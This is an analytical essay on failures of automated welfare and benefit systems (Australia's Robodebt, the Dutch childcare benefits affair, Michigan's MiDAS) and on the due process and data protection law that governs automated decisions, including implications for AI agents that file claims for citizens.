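Governments could reduce the conflict by having one body run the assistant and another pay the benefit. Britain and the United States already do this to some extent, since the Government Digital Service and the General Services Administration run the assistants but do not pay benefits. Separation does little to protect confidentiality unless the law also stops the paying office from obtaining draft answers and abandoned questions. A legal duty to act in the claimant's interest would be a stronger remedy. Public defenders are a precedent, because the state pays them but they owe loyalty and confidentiality to the accused.

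Supporters of official agents can reply that private ones have conflicts of interest too. A claims company on commission gains by exaggerating claims, and a general assistant's provider may have little interest in whether a claim succeeds. The state's agent can also use better data. Universal Credit already takes most employees' earnings from their employers' payroll reports, so an official assistant could have used the woman's actual earnings of 0 and 1,200 instead of an average. Auditors can examine an official agent before launch, which they cannot do with a citizen's agent, and check whether its mistakes mostly save the office money.

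The argument is convincing for facts the state already holds, such as earnings, addresses and previous payments. It is weaker for pain, care needs and relationships, where the claim depends on what the agent asks and how it words the answers. An audit would help there too, but only if the auditors looked for underclaiming and published what they found. The argument is weakest for appeals, because the office would be helping to write the case against its own decision and would know the citizen's doubts before the hearing.

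## What inquiries into automated benefit systems found

In the invented case, the citizen's own agent averaged her earnings. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government averaged the earnings of hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients and demanded money based on the result. Dutch tax officials and Michigan's unemployment agency caused comparable disasters while looking for overpaid benefits. Governments ran all three systems, and none used a language model. But judges and public inquiries have examined these systems closely, and nobody has yet studied AI agents' filings on a similar scale.

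### How Robodebt turned true reports into debts

The Australian scheme, which became known as Robodebt, compared the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with tax office records. Those records showed only what each employer had paid a person over a longer period, often a year, so the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period before making the comparison.

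Suppose a man is covered by the same rules as the woman in the invented case, which pay 700 a fortnight less half of any earnings above 300. He earns 1,200 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then he loses his job, lives on benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
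| Actual earnings | 1,200 | 0 |
| Earnings after averaging | 600 | 600 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | 700 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | 700 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | 550 |
| False debt | 0 | 150 |

The software spreads his 15,600 evenly over the year and so counts 600 as income in each fortnight when he was out of work. It therefore charges him 150 for each of those 13 fortnights, or 1,950 in total, although he owes nothing. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then headed the tribunal for benefit appeals, said in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, that the department that ran Centrelink also assumed that overpayments were the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee". The fee brings the man's bill to 2,145.

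The same method would have missed the woman's real overpayment, because her agent reported the same average the software would have calculated. A check based on averages also rejects true reports of uneven earnings.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who later analysed the data for the official inquiry, warned about robodebt's use of income averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

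The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$1,970 each. Some of these people did owe money. When officials recalculated the debts from actual earnings, some equalled or exceeded what the person had already repaid. Even in those cases, averaged earnings gave the government no legal basis for demanding the money.

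### Making people disprove the figure

Before Robodebt, the department also matched its data with the tax office's, but an official then reviewed the cases with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The official often asked the employer for details. Kyrou explained that under Robodebt the department stopped doing this and gave recipients an income figure to contradict. If they didn't reply, or officials found their explanation unsatisfactory, the department treated the averaged figure as proof of a debt.

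The scheme shifted the work of obtaining payroll records from the department to people who were less able to do it. The department had the power to demand these records from employers, while a former waiter, for example, could only ask for them. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, the waiter might have needed payslips from a café that had closed. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a comparison of benefit fraud systems in three countries, adds that some people clicked "next" on the website without realising that they were accepting the debt.

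Under Robodebt, the reversal also meant that a person who never saw the letter acquired a debt without the office having to find evidence for it. The government could then recover the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

### Why 431 tribunal decisions did not stop it

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who appealed won. Kyrou reported that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the use of averaging, the most important issue, in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in around 114. People therefore succeeded on that issue in about 79% of these decisions, but there was only roughly one decision for every 800 people the scheme charged.

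In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission did not address whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, its lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge it.

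The department cancelled or reconsidered debts when it lost at the tribunal and went on averaging for everyone else. It could do this because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so people appealing had no way to find out that others had won on the same argument. The department should have told the tribunal about the Carney ruling in later cases, but it didn't. It also never took an adverse decision to the tribunal's second level, where it would have had to defend averaging and the decision would probably have been published. One internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to challenge a decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

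The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, looked into the scheme in 2017, but officials misled the investigation. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on averaging was invalid, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. That month, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

Parliament has since replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law. Its president has to report systemic problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou thought these powers would have forced a decision on Robodebt in March 2017. He acknowledged that a department could still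 avoid a ruling by settling the case, so the duty to report problems is probably the more reliable safeguard.

### Whom the Royal Commission held responsible

In August 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations.

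The commission traced the illegality to decisions officials made before the software ran. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the agency to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the proposal would need new legislation. By early March the version of the proposal intended for the Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

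Morrison, who later became prime minister, knew that the plan relied on averaging. The commission found that he allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison rejected the findings. The commission also criticised Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in 2016, for using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme.

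The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not engage in corrupt conduct. The two were senior officials. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) records that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

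No court has ruled on whether any official is liable to the victims. The class action eventually included a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known, or recklessly ignored, that an act was unlawful and that it would probably harm someone. Beach considered the claim hard to prove against individuals but stronger from 2017, when the problems had become obvious. He thought that if it succeeded, it would have been easy to make the government liable for its officials. The class action also alleged negligence, but Qian (2026) points out in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System* that it ended without a ruling on that either.

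The misfeasance claim depends on what officials knew, so it would be of little use against an unintended software error. It could become relevant if someone told the office about the error and the office carried on anyway.

### The two Robodebt settlements

The government settled the class action in November 2020. According to a timeline in The Conversation, it agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* notes that the A$112 million also had to cover legal costs. The court approved the settlement in June 2021, and the government distributed the interest in 2022.

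The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two victims cited this evidence when they asked to appeal against the approval of the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

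If the man in the example had repaid his A$2,145, he would have got it back after the first settlement. Under the second, he could choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Someone who repaid nothing gets A$1,000, but has to show that the debt caused them a loss. People who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives can claim if a Robodebt contributed to a death and they became mentally ill as a result.

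People who received a Robodebt letter and sent in their real earnings get nothing if officials based the debt on those earnings. Some of them objected that the letters had distressed them too. Victims also had to register for the second settlement, but not for the first. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered, fewer than a third of the people the government had unlawfully charged.

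In October 2026 Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onwards for individual assessments. Some people will therefore have waited more than ten years. SBS reported that the Royal Commission had thought a compensation scheme too complex and had recommended higher benefits instead. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. In 2015 ministers expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

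### The Dutch rule of full repayment

The Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance and calculates the correct amount after the year ends. The benefit covers up to 90% of the cost for low-income families, and the parents pay the rest. For years the authority demanded the whole benefit back if parents could not prove that they had paid all of their own share.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, and a mother receives €9,000 in benefit but pays only €500 of the remaining €1,000. One fair approach would be to treat the cost as €9,500 and give her 90% of that, €8,550, so that she repays €450. Under the authority's rule, she had to repay the full €9,000. A missing signature or contract could have the same effect.

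The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, accepted the authority's mistaken view that the law required full repayment. It held this position for years, until it changed its interpretation in October 2019 and allowed the authority to take account of what parents had actually paid. Before then, a parent with a good lawyer could have appealed to the Council of State and still lost. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal usually recognised the department's mistake, but the department ignored its findings.

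The authority also used software to choose whom to check. From 2013, a risk model trained on earlier applications scored each new one by how likely it was to contain errors. Officials then examined those with the highest scores. Gilman explains that the model associated risk with low incomes and ethnic minorities. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Gilman cites an estimate that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be suspected of fraud.

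The repayment rule set the size of the debts, though campaigners have concentrated, with good reason, on the model. If the model had chosen parents at random, the rule would have ruined a different group of families. The combination was worse than either alone because the model directed the strictest checks at the families least able to repay.

### Parents under suspicion because of their childminding agency

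The case that exposed the affair began with an intermediary, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Parents who use a childminder have to go through a registered agency to get the benefit. The agency matches them with a childminder and passes on their payments, and some agencies also help with the application. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, to pursue "facilitators", meaning businesses it suspected of helping people get benefits by fraud. The team gave the Eindhoven agency the case number CAF 11.

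In 2014 the authority stopped paying the benefit to parents who used that agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. It asked them for contracts, invoices and bank statements, and often rejected what they sent without telling them what was missing. Some parents lost the childcare they needed to keep working, and the authority demanded earlier payments back.

Parliamentary investigators later criticised officials for assuming that 80% of the people in such cases were cheating. Even if that assumption had been right, stopping every payment would have punished about 46 innocent families among the 232 covered by the National Ombudsman's 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*. The Ombudsman found the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation.

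In March 2017, the Council of State ruled in the case of one CAF 11 parent that the authority should not have stopped the benefit. That month, an internal lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The CAF 11 parents began to receive compensation only at the end of 2019, after an outside committee found that the authority had been biased against them from the start.

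A parent in this position could do very little. The law required her to use an agency, and she couldn't see what it had done for other customers. Even if her own paperwork was in order, officials read it looking for signs of the agency's fraud.

### The label that ruled out a payment plan

The authority could also label a parent's debt as the result of intent or gross fault. Parents with this label could not get a personal payment plan with instalments their household could afford, and the authority refused to join settlements of their debts with other creditors. A family with €50 a month to spare would need 15 years to repay €9,000, but the authority could deduct far more than €50 a month from their other benefits.

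Gilman cites research showing that the government could not produce evidence of wrongful intent in 94% of cases. Officials had in effect labelled parents as intentional wrongdoers without checking whether this was true. The label did the most harm to parents who could least afford the debt, because it denied them a repayment plan, which richer parents would not need because they could pay at once.

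Two parliamentary inquiries investigated the Dutch childcare benefits affair. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020) concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, successive ministers, the members of parliament who had passed a strict law with no exception for hardship, and the administrative judges who had upheld it. The government resigned in January 2021.

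*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", February 2024), the report of a wider inquiry into fraud policy, reached a similar conclusion about government, parliament and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again. Spreading responsibility across these institutions was fair, but it made it harder to identify anyone who should personally answer for a particular family's debt.

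Gilman puts the number of parents accused at up to 30,000. By 2025 the government had recognised over 40,000 victims, a higher number partly because it came to include people who were harmed by the repayment rule but not accused of fraud. The authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into care. The debts may have contributed, but the figure alone does not show how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

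The government promised each victim €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. Payment has been slow, and Gilman reports that some families' private debts continued to grow while they waited. The flat sum was meant to be quick, but a parent who lost a house gets the same amount as one who repaid €2,000. People with larger losses can apply for more, but they have to prove the additional loss.

### How Michigan's software found people guilty of fraud

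Michigan introduced its $47 million system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Around the same time, the state's unemployment agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly everyone who investigated fraud. By August 2015 the agency had accused more than 40,000 people of fraud.

MiDAS averaged earnings too, spreading what an employer had paid someone over a quarter evenly across the weeks. A woman who earned $600 a week for six weeks and was then unemployed for seven would appear to have earned about $277 every week, so her truthful reports of no earnings would look false. Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS then issued a finding that the person had lied.

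Gilman describes the procedure, largely from court records:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy, sometimes in a claim up to six years old.
2. It posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The agency did not write, email or phone to say that the questionnaire was there.
3. If the person did not reply, or answered "yes" to one of the questions, the system recorded fraud.
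4. The agency sent a letter demanding repayment without explaining the facts behind the decision. It often used the wrong address or sent no letter at all.
5. The person had 30 days to appeal. The agency left over 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

Most people had stopped claiming long before the questionnaire arrived and had no reason to check their accounts. The appeal period had usually expired by the time they learned of the decision. Some found out when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

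The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment. At that rate, a false debt of $1,950 would have become $9,750 before interest. The agency's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. One of Gilman's sources reports that more than 1,000 people went bankrupt, while another reports more than 11,000.

In 2016 a review of over 22,000 of the automated findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Some of the people in those cases may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but the software could not distinguish mistakes from fraud and recorded fraud every time. The other 7% are weak evidence for the system, since accusing enough people would catch some who were guilty.

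Michigan's administrative judges noticed problems with the automated fraud findings early, and one described the agency's evidence as "laughable, were it not such a serious matter". According to the Detroit Free Press, which Gilman cites, the agency's managers complained about critical judges to an official in the hearing system, who pressured the judges. The automated findings stopped in 2015 after a federal lawsuit, press reports and pressure from the federal government. In 2017 the state refunded $20.8 million, dropped criminal charges against 186 people and passed a law requiring a person to take part in fraud decisions.

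### What the Michigan courts awarded

No public inquiry like Australia's examined MiDAS, so the question of responsibility went to the courts. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let victims seek money from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million in 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. People who had to repay before their appeals ended brought a separate case, *Saunders*, in which the state agreed to pay $55 million. That settlement was still awaiting final approval in spring 2025.

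In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, the plaintiffs sued officials and companies behind the system. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed the due process claim against agency officials to proceed. The court described a process in which "no human being took part", although at that stage it had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true. In 2023 the same court dismissed the officials from the case. Two of the contractors settled the following year, one for $120,000 and one for $60,000.

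The $180,000 is less than 0.4% of what MiDAS cost. That comparison is a little unfair to the contractors, because only four people had sued, and $45,000 each is a substantial sum. The other 40,000 or so victims got nothing from the companies that built the software. For most of them, the state was the only party worth suing, and they needed a ruling from the state's highest court to establish that they could.

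### Failures the systems share

The mistakes in the software were simple. Averaging misstates the income of people who work irregular shifts, and the Dutch repayment rule needed no computer. The harm grew because the offices treated a mismatch or a missing document as evidence against the person and started collecting before anyone had investigated. People then had to disprove a claim that the office had never properly explained. Officials also had a reason not to look too closely, since Australian ministers had already counted the savings in their budget and Michigan was collecting the penalties.

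Each office received warnings from its own lawyers or from judges. The legal advice in Canberra came before the scheme started, and the Dutch memo came nearly three years before the first compensation. These warnings concerned individual cases or confidential proposals, so the recipients could keep them secret. An appeal system that decides cases privately and one at a time has no good way to stop a mistake that affects 400,000 people.

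Many reformers conclude that a human should make the final decision. The Michigan case suggests that this would help, because an investigator who phoned the claimant could have learned about the seven weeks without work. In the Dutch case, though, officials checked the applications that the model selected, and people ran the CAF team, chose its targets and applied the label of gross fault. Their involvement protected hardly anyone, because they had a harsh rule to apply and believed that most of the parents were guilty.

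### Which findings apply to a citizen's agent

The findings about ministers, budgets and official secrecy apply mainly to the state's own software, because a citizen's agent has no savings target and can't seize a tax refund or record a finding of fraud. Its provider also has no power over the citizen beyond the contract. Other findings also apply to citizens' agents, and a few are more serious there.

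| Failure in the state systems | If a citizen's agent is involved |
|---|---|
| One misread rule affected everybody | It affects every user of the product in the same circumstances |
| People had to disprove the office's figure | Harder, because the false figure is in the person's own filing |
| Notices went to accounts nobody opened | Likely again if the agent reads the inbox and fails to pass on a notice |
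| The office presumed fault | A mismatch that software caused looks the same as a lie |
| Officials kept adverse rulings quiet | A provider could settle complaints one at a time without telling other users |

The man charged 1,950 could point to his own truthful reports, but the woman whose agent averaged her earnings has 26 false reports in her name. If an office with a system like MiDAS compared them with her weekly payroll records, it would find a discrepancy in every fortnight and might conclude that she had lied each time.

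Agents could also have helped Robodebt's victims by reading the letter, gathering old payslips and bank statements, and drafting the appeal. This would have removed much of the burden that the department had shifted to them. If a tenth of the 433,000 had appealed, the tribunal would have faced about 43,000 cases. That would have been a serious case of agentic flooding, but it would also have made the rulings much harder for the department to hide. An office that responds to a surge in appeals only by making it harder to appeal may be suppressing evidence that its decisions are wrong.

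A mass error would be harder to correct if a citizen's agent had made it. The Australian government knew whom it had charged and could cancel the debts itself. A provider that discovers its product has been averaging earnings can identify its users, but it can't reopen their claims. The benefits office can, but if the agent used the citizens' own logins, the office won't know which claims to reopen unless the provider gives it a list. Customers might reasonably fear what the office would do with that list.

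The CAF 11 case justifies that fear. If every filing carried an identifier for the software behind it, as some proposals for mandates would allow, an office could find all the claims affected by a faulty product in an afternoon. It could just as quickly stop paying everyone who had used the product. In the earlier example of 100,000 forms, about 18,000 of which had a mistake, stopping every payment would cut off about 82,000 people whose claims were correct. An office should use the identifier to decide which claims to check first, and keep paying each person until it finds something wrong with that person's own claim.

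## What the law requires of automated decisions

An American welfare office that suspects a recipient is ineligible generally has to keep paying her until it has heard her side. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and it applies whether an official or a computer raised the suspicion. European legislators have written separate rules for automated decisions.

### Hearing people before the money stops

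Before *Goldberg*, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice, with reasons, before stopping their payments, and let them object in writing to a senior official. They could not appear in person or question witnesses until after the payments stopped. The US Supreme Court found this unconstitutional because someone with no other income may be unable to buy food while she waits for a later hearing.

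The hearing can be informal. The recipient must be able to speak, bring a lawyer and challenge the evidence against her. An impartial official must decide solely on the evidence presented at the hearing and give reasons. Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the state would have to keep paying people who were cheating, with little chance of getting the money back.

Six years later, the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited the rule. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons, considered his written reply and stopped his benefit. A hearing would have taken more than a year. The Court held that Eldridge could wait, because disability benefit does not depend on poverty and doctors can give their evidence in writing. It weighed three factors:

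- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Both cases concerned people already receiving a benefit. The Supreme Court has not decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection, although several federal appeals courts have held that they do.

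### The three factors in numbers

The Court put no figures on its factors, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose software decides 100,000 cases and gets 4% of them wrong, and each error does 1,950 of harm. Having an official check every case would cost 40 per case and cut the error rate to 1%.

| | Software alone | With human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 4,000 | 1,000 |
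| Harm | 7.8 million | 1.95 million |
| Cost of checks | 0 | 4 million |
| Harm and cost together | 7.8 million | 5.95 million |

The checks cost 4 million and prevent 5.85 million of harm, so they are worth having if they cost up to 58.50 a case. If they reduced the error rate only to 2%, they would prevent 3.9 million of harm, which is less than they cost. An office that doesn't know its error rate therefore can't tell whether its checks are worth the cost.

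Checking everyone may also be wasteful. If the office could pick out 20,000 risky cases that contained 2,400 of the 3,000 avoidable errors, it would spend 800,000 to prevent 4.68 million of harm.

The calculation counts the harm as 1,950 no matter who loses the money, but a person without savings may lose her home before she gets it back, while a person with savings may suffer little. Justice William Brennan noted in his *Mathews* dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The calculation also ignores who bears the errors, so the total would be the same if all 1,000 remaining mistakes affected people with irregular shifts. *Mathews* leaves room for this problem because it bases procedural rules on "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

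People may also value a hearing for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised *Mathews* in 1976 for neglecting dignity and trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found some support for this concern in a British survey experiment with invented scenarios about tax, welfare and bail. Descriptions of efficient AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions emphasised that decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, trust and the sense of control both fell sharply.

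The US Supreme Court did not treat its test as pure arithmetic either. It said cost alone could not decide the matter, and it was wary of error statistics. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of decisions taken to a hearing were reversed. The government preferred a reversal rate of 3.3%, which was a share of all terminations and left out early corrections. Neither figure counted wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

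### Reasons detailed enough to answer

Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities led to the most useful American rulings on software that sets benefits. The state gave each participant an annual budget for care at home. An assessor recorded the person's needs, and a statistical model used them to calculate the budget. The model started from a constant and added or subtracted money for each characteristic. For one woman, it subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

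In July 2011 the state changed the model. The constant fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, some of the weights changed, and needing help with mobility no longer counted. Many budgets fell. The letters gave the new amount and mentioned an assessment, but did not explain the reduction.

The Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) upheld an order blocking the cuts. Due process requires the state to give reasons detailed enough for the person to prepare a response, and a figure alone does not meet that standard. The state argued that nobody had lost anything yet, because the budget only set a limit for a care plan that officials would approve later. The judges rejected this because the limit in practice determined how much care a person could get.

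The following year, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho examined the model itself. The state had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, about a fifth, because the rest contained errors or gaps. Its own staff estimated that the budget was too low for 10% to 15% of participants. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, officials raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with low budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so that rate can't be applied to all budgets.

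The judge ruled that the model was unreliable enough to violate due process, and ordered the state to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly. The state also had to define the "health and safety" standard for raising a budget. The state had kept an assessment booklet out of hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, and the judge required that people have access to the parts they needed to challenge their scores.

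Good reasons for a decision are of little use to people who can't act on them. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state admitted it did nothing to ensure that people without family or a willing volunteer could appeal. The judge required the state to obtain a commitment from a competent helper before confirming any cut.

### Whether due process should include measuring accuracy

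*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that what the Idaho judge ordered should be a general duty. An office cannot weigh the risk of a wrong decision, the second factor in *Mathews*, if it has never measured that risk, so the paper concludes that adopting AI without testing it probably violates due process. It considers appeals a poor substitute for testing, because they correct one case at a time and courts tend to focus on the wording of notices. It cites the litigation over Michigan's MiDAS system as an example.

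They want the amount of testing to depend on what is at stake. A low-risk tool might need only a benchmark, while one that affects benefits could need a pilot, continuous checks or, occasionally, a randomised trial. They point out that the US tax authority has tested its telephone helpline for decades. In the late 1970s, government auditors rang it with test questions and found that about 87% of the answers were correct. The authority set up its own programme of test calls in 1988 and reported 90.4% accuracy in 2023.

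Unemployment offices have been less thorough. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a tool to clear holds on claims. Its predicted error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. Under the federal quality measure, 29% to 33% of ordinary decisions had problems, but that measure also counted faults such as poor explanations, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the tool did better than the staff. Wisconsin declined to test the tool continuously.

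One objection is that offices rarely measure how well their human staff perform either. If only AI has to pass a test, an office may keep a worse manual system to avoid testing. Missouri's food assistance agency, without using any AI, violated due process because it had too few staff to give applicants the interviews they needed. Ho and colleagues accept the objection and would let offices run small pilots, with safeguards, while they measure their existing performance for the first time.

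The proposal is persuasive about mistakes that affect many people. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong and 5% of the people affected appeal. Even if they all win, appeals correct only 200 decisions. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about 40 wrong ones. That is enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly 1.2 percentage points and probably to spot a common cause. The office could then correct the other 3,800.

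An office can only measure accuracy against what it believes to be the right answer. Dutch officials thought the law required parents to repay the whole childcare benefit, so an audit against that rule would have rated their demands as highly accurate. An appeal lets people argue that the rule itself is wrong. Even if only 1% of decisions are mistaken, a person can't tell from that figure whether hers is one of them. Offices therefore need both accuracy measurements and appeals, and a good accuracy score should not be a reason to take away hearings.

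American states are adopting these tools quickly. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reported in June 2026 that some states were introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Florida's legislature had included an AI check of food assistance eligibility in its 2027 budget, and New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment claims. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027 will give states more to process. Advocates told Axios they saw little evidence of safeguards.

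Federal law may also restrict how much states can automate. It requires the "personnel" who certify food assistance claims to be civil servants appointed on merit. Ho and colleagues note that a state could try to avoid the rule by arguing that software isn't personnel.

### Europe's rules for decisions by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Granting, refusing or reclaiming a benefit has such effects. The article applies to simple programs as well as AI. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law.

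Public offices mostly rely on a law that authorises the automated decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR leaves their details to each legislature. For decisions based on consent or a contract, the GDPR expressly guarantees the right to have a human intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the result.

The EU's Court of Justice has made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefit office could not avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. It is less clear whether the article covers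 a score that only selects people for investigation, as in the Dutch affair.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Idaho judge had reached a similar compromise over the copyrighted booklet.

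The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It classes most of these systems as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check data quality and design for accuracy and human oversight. The public authority must assign trained people with the power to intervene, keep logs, assess the effect on fundamental rights and tell people that it is using the system.

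These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers systems for access to essential services. The Act will also not cover some harmful software, because its definition of AI generally excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A program that averages annual earnings, as Robodebt did, would probably fall outside the definition, though the GDPR would still apply to it.

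### Germany, Britain and Australia

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an office may issue a fully automated decision only if a law allows it and the office has no discretion or room for judgement. Calculating a fixed fee can qualify, but deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an exception cannot.

Decisions about benefits and taxes have their own, looser rules. An office may automate them if nothing about the case calls for an official, and a benefit office must take account of relevant facts that its automated procedure would miss. German tax returns have a text field for such facts, and a taxpayer who fills it in can take the return out of fully automated processing. AI agents could weaken this safeguard if a popular agent filled in the field for every user, because officials would have to read thousands of unnecessary explanations to find the ones that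 matter.

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine for a wider range of reasons, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including the health records that matter for disability benefits. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. British benefit law has allowed computers to make decisions since 1998, as long as an official is responsible for the computer.

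Australian courts have struggled with the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter counts as a decision at all. In *Pintarich* (2018), the tax office sent a taxpayer a letter offering to settle his debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, apparently including interest. He paid, but the tax office then demanded more interest, explaining that an official had entered details into a template without seeing the finished letter. Two of the three federal judges held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion as well as communicate it. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, warning that the law had to adapt to agencies that automate their decisions.

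The ruling puts people at risk, because an office could disown a favourable letter on the ground that nobody had thought about it. Parliament has prevented this only in particular statutes. Australian social security law, for example, treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's secretary.

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendation and ran a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, but Parliament does not appear to have passed such a framework. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform of privacy law will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs.

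| | When a machine may decide alone | What the person can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| EU | With a legal basis, a contract or explicit consent | An explanation, and safeguards that partly depend on national law |
| Germany, general rule | If a law allows it and no judgement is needed | The ordinary right to object and go to court |
| UK | Generally, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention |
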